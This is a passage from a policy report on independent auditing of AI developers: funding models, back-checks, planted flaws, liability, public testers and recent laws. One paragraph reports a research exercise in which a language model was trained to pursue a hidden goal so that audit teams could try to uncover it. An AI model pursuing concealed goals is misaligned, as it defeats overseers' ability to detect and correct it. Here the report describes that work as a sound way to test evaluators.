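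An IVO would bid for a job by submitting a plan that names the version to test, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would reject technically weak bids before comparing the prices of the rest. The company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed each stage, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

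If the company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator could order it to. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding records. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements, including these three.

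| | Who pays | Who controls the work | Main weakness as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator (PCAOB) | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | The regulator, under the Securities and Exchange Commission | Companies still choose and pay their own auditors |
| Britain's "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator orders the review, and either it or the firm appoints the reviewer | The regulator orders a review case by case |
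| Meta Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Board members, whose contracts Meta can't end without the trustees' consent | The trust depends on Meta for more money |

None of these is a full precedent for the plan. The PCAOB's fee pays for inspections of auditors rather than for audits, so it shows that a government can collect such a levy but not that pooled money produces better audits. Gujarat's experiment is closer because the auditors were paid from a central pool, though the money came from the researchers rather than the plants.

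All four of the paper's authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would gain from a levy. They want IVOs to examine everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as well as catastrophic risks. Each evaluation would cover one version of a system in one setting, so the fund might have to pay for a very large number of them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Industry fees would pay for the work, and companies could choose whether to join. An opt-in scheme is easier to start, but a developer that expects an adverse finding can stay out. NHTSA gave up its voluntary programme for driverless cars after concluding that few companies would join. The government could encourage companies to join by buying AI only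 from those that do.

### Back-checks and planted flaws

Back-checks can give testers the incentive they lack to look for failures. Kalkar and colleagues want the body that designates IVOs to review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes cases and those that draw credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would redo the work at its own expense. One with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its status.

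Suppose that in the invented example, the administrator back-checks one audit in five, the second team finds 90% of the flaws the vendor missed, and a vendor caught this way loses future assignments worth $400,000. The back-checks raise the value of a finding by $72,000, to $112,000. The vendor now searches for about 12 days and finds the flaw 46% of the time, without a higher fee.

Such reviews can turn up a lot of poor work. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors judged that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, though they chose many of those audits because they were risky. But the reviews can fail if the vendor knows which jobs the inspectors will check. KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections from PCAOB staff and reworked its files, for which it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

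A second team can make mistakes too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing the Audit* that unnoticed faults in how auditors check AI benchmarks can produce the audits' conclusions. A disagreement between two evaluators should therefore lead to an investigation before any penalty.

Planting flaws is an easier way to measure how well a vendor searches. The administrator puts known flaws into a copy of the system and counts how many the vendor finds. In the earlier example, telling a diligent vendor from a careless one took about 300 back-checks when the second team was no better than the diligent vendor. The same comparison would take about 25 planted flaws, because the administrator already knows where they are.

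The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real flaws remain. If a vendor finds $k$ of $m$ planted flaws and $n$ real ones, the estimated total of real flaws is

$$\frac{nm}{k}$$

A vendor that found 12 of 20 planted flaws and six real ones has probably missed about four other real flaws. Readers of a clean report usually don't know the vendor's detection rate, $d$, which here is 60%. If there was a 30% chance of a serious flaw before testing, a clean report from this vendor would lower it to about 15%. These estimates assume that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. Twenty flaws is also a small sample, so the vendor's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

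Undercover investigators have tested American airport screeners this way. In 2015 ABC News reported that the investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past the screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

The method can also work for AI. In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could prompt the model but couldn't examine its internals or training data, did not. An experiment like this tests both the evaluators and the access they are given.

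Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such tests into evaluators' normal work, as some forensic laboratories do, so that evaluators can't tell which cases are real. But a developer that helps plant a flaw could tip off the vendor. Vendors might also learn to look for the kinds of flaw that administrators tend to plant, which can't include dangers the administrators haven't thought of.

### Separating testing from advice

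Kalkar and colleagues propose banning IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, much as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act restricts auditors. The ban would reduce $V$ and keep vendors from judging their own repairs.

Barring evaluators from selling advice to the developers they test also deprives those developers of some useful help, because the people who found a flaw may know best how to fix it. A rule would have to distinguish paid advice from the recommendations that belong in any good report. Financial auditors can still sell advice to thousands of companies they don't audit, but an AI evaluator has only a few large developers to work for, so it might have to give up either advising or evaluating most of them.

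### Liability and insurance

Lawmakers can give vendors more to lose from missing a failure by making them liable, or less by protecting them from lawsuits. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have given IVOs immunity except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Such immunity protects evaluators from developers that sue over honest adverse findings, but it also leaves careless evaluators with little to fear in court. A narrower rule could block those developers' lawsuits and still let injured people sue for negligence.

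Brundage and colleagues propose protection only for auditors that follow established best practices. This gives auditors a reason to follow those practices, but not to do more than they require.

Insurance could create a buyer of safety tests that wants to find failures. Since the 1860s, American insurers have inspected the boilers they cover because they pay if one explodes. An insurer pays even if no one can prove that its inspector was careless, so it has a stronger reason to look for failures than a vendor whose mistakes are hard to trace.

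That market barely exists for catastrophic AI risks. A Fortune article (2026) argued that insurers lack trusted outside assessments to base such cover on, and that independent verification could provide them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require the AI companies that governments buy from to carry explicit cover. Even then, an insurer would probably cap its payments, leaving it no financial reason to look for harm far beyond the cap.

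Investors may also demand audits. In January, Fortune (2026) reported Miles Brundage's view that AI companies that went public could face shareholder lawsuits if they skipped audits and something went wrong. Anthropic has since gone public. But a company worried about lawsuits might settle for any audit that looks respectable, even a shallow one.

### Public testers

A government tester doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done more than 40 evaluations since 2024, according to The Next Web. It had agreements with only Anthropic and OpenAI until 2026, when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

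These agreements are voluntary, so developers can still refuse access. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the centre describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an independent evaluator. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version, costing $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Even the highest estimate of the running cost is less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in its work with Accenture.

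Public testers can also be secretive. The Cato Institute (2026) criticised the White House's testing framework because outsiders won't know the criteria, the evaluators or even which companies are involved. A government might act on a secret finding, but customers can't, and voters can't tell whether officials ignored it.

Another option is a specialised regulator that industry pays for. Faegre Drinker (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI body similar to FINRA. American brokers fund FINRA, which regulates them under government supervision.

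### What the laws require

The laws passed so far do more to define who may audit than to change who picks and pays the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues list no pooled fund in any of the American laws and bills they compare.

| Law or proposal | Must developers get an audit? | Who approves auditors? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Yes, large developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody, though the law sets conditions |
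| California SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency designates IVOs and registers AI auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | No | The state, for up to five IVOs |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Yes, the largest developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |
| EU Code of Practice, published 2025 | Yes, for companies that sign, with exceptions | Nobody |

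Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks and pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the results. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the text doesn't define the term. This rule would presumably exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it may not exclude one that had a large business partnership with it. An auditor could also still hope to be hired again the next year.

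The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer can require it to work on site and limit note-taking. The auditor's report must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report that it has redacted itself. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state also receives a redacted copy.

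*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer that breaks the law can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It lists no penalty for a careless auditor. The signature makes a bad audit easier to trace, but the auditor's main risks are lawsuits and lost clients.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes this as measuring companies against their own promises. A developer that promises little can therefore pass more easily, as a manufacturer with a modest security target can under the Common Criteria.

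GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that California's governor approved the bill on September 9. An organisation can apply for IVO status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to hire an IVO, and those that want an evaluation can still choose their own vendor. California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. An early draft, summarised by LegiPlex, would also have let the public report auditors' misconduct to the state. Losing official status would hurt a vendor only if its clients cared about it.

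Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, but a company that an IVO has verified can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This encourages companies to take part and makes a pass more valuable, so if companies can choose among the five IVOs, they'll have a reason to prefer the most lenient. Kalkar and colleagues' summary gives no rule on who pays, who sees the report or how the state would punish a careless IVO.

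**Federal proposals.** The FRONTIER AI Act would have auditors of the largest developers judge whether safety practices are good enough, not just whether companies follow them. An IVO that needs a Department of Commerce licence has something to lose if the department can revoke it for poor work. With licensing alone, developers could still choose among the licensed firms. Irwin reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress.

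Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which became public in October. Evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), so the government couldn't punish a careless evaluator by revoking one. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If an evaluator reported serious weaknesses below that threshold, the developer would face no legal consequence. The evaluator would face the most pressure when deciding whether a danger was imminent.

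The EU's Code of Practice requires independent assessments in certain situations, as an article in Tech Policy Press notes. The developer chooses the evaluator and normally bears the cost. It can skip the independent assessment if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office with the developer's own, but the public may see only a summary. The code binds only the companies that sign it, so it has no penalty for a careless evaluator. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, which takes the choice away from the developer.

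A Massachusetts bill would go further than Illinois's law. Irwin reports that it would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text in mid-November.

### Levels of assurance

Audits that satisfy the same law can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers the difference.

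AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at how the company manages risk. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't yet technically or organisationally possible.

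METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's employee survey only because the company had shared its correspondence. An auditor at a higher level would depend less on the company's openness.

The levels measure how deeply an auditor can look, so a high one doesn't show that the auditor was willing to report what it found. Brundage and colleagues propose separate safeguards for independence. Auditors would disclose financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body like the PCAOB that could take away auditors' accreditation.

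Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter entry rules. The question is still important, but her firm's interest is a reason to check whether any new rules test auditors' skill or mainly protect established firms.

### Too few evaluators, too little time

Irwin quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier: "the AI universe is a very small one". Strict independence rules further reduce the number of eligible testers by excluding people with recent ties to developers.

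The shortage of evaluators depends on how much testing the law requires. Suppose five developers each need two audits a year, and each audit takes two person-years, about as much as Apollo's work at OpenAI. That would take 20 full-time evaluators, and back-checking a fifth of the audits would take four more. Finding 24 people is hard but seems possible by 2028. Evaluating thousands of business uses, as Kalkar and colleagues would like, would take far more.

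They suggest training programmes, teams that combine several organisations' skills, and grants for new IVOs. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin's publication that under their planned bill the government would do some of the work until there were enough IVOs. A slow start is probably better than licensing unqualified firms to meet a deadline.

Developers also worry that outsiders could leak their secrets or let attackers steal a model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to examine models' internals to uncover hidden risks, and considers how they could do so securely. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's pilot of secure access. AVERI is the non-profit that Miles Brundage leads. Google's researchers said the company couldn't see the evaluator's prompts, so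 it couldn't tune its model to pass them. That helps with testing a model, but evaluators who interview staff or read internal documents still need confidentiality rules.

Assigning testers to developers could also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, and their bidding process could take up much of that time. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

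An administrator could save time by approving evaluators in advance and keeping them on standing contracts. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as management, extra reviews after major releases, and automated monitoring in between. A conclusion would expire once its assumptions no longer held. Standing contracts might make evaluators too familiar with a developer, so the administrator would need to rotate them occasionally.

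### Capture of the fund

A fund gives its administrator the power to choose evaluators, so companies and politicians will have reason to influence the administrator instead. The US Food and Drug Administration has depended partly on drug companies' fees since 1992, and it negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. A fund with five large contributors could depend on them just as much.

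Kalkar and colleagues propose that payments to the fund be compulsory and made in advance, that the fund keep reserves, and that a public body approve its budget. These rules would make it harder for a company to threaten the fund's income. They would do less against political pressure, since the public body that approves the budget can also cut it.

One administrator's blind spots could also affect every evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an intellectual "monoculture" among evaluators who share developers' social networks and ideas about AI risk. They propose rotating assignments and reserving some money for newcomers, but admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to detect than financial ones.

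### False comfort from compulsory audits

Requiring audits can make people feel safer without making the product safer. Kalkar and colleagues cite Keller Scholl's July 2026 article, *Don't Let Independent AI Audits Provide a False Sense of Safety*, for a warning from the 2008 financial crisis, when investors relied on ratings that banks had shopped around for. Miranda Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* also warns that audits can become checkbox exercises that "provide false confidence".

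Removing the client's power to choose the vendor would stop that kind of shopping, but a shallow audit by an assigned vendor could still mislead people. Kalkar and colleagues would require each public statement to describe what the evaluators examined and the limits of their conclusions. Those details help people who read them, but many buyers of security reports never open the reports. A short figure, such as the share of planted flaws that the vendor found, would be harder to overlook. Illinois will require auditors to describe their methods, but not to measure how often those methods find a flaw.
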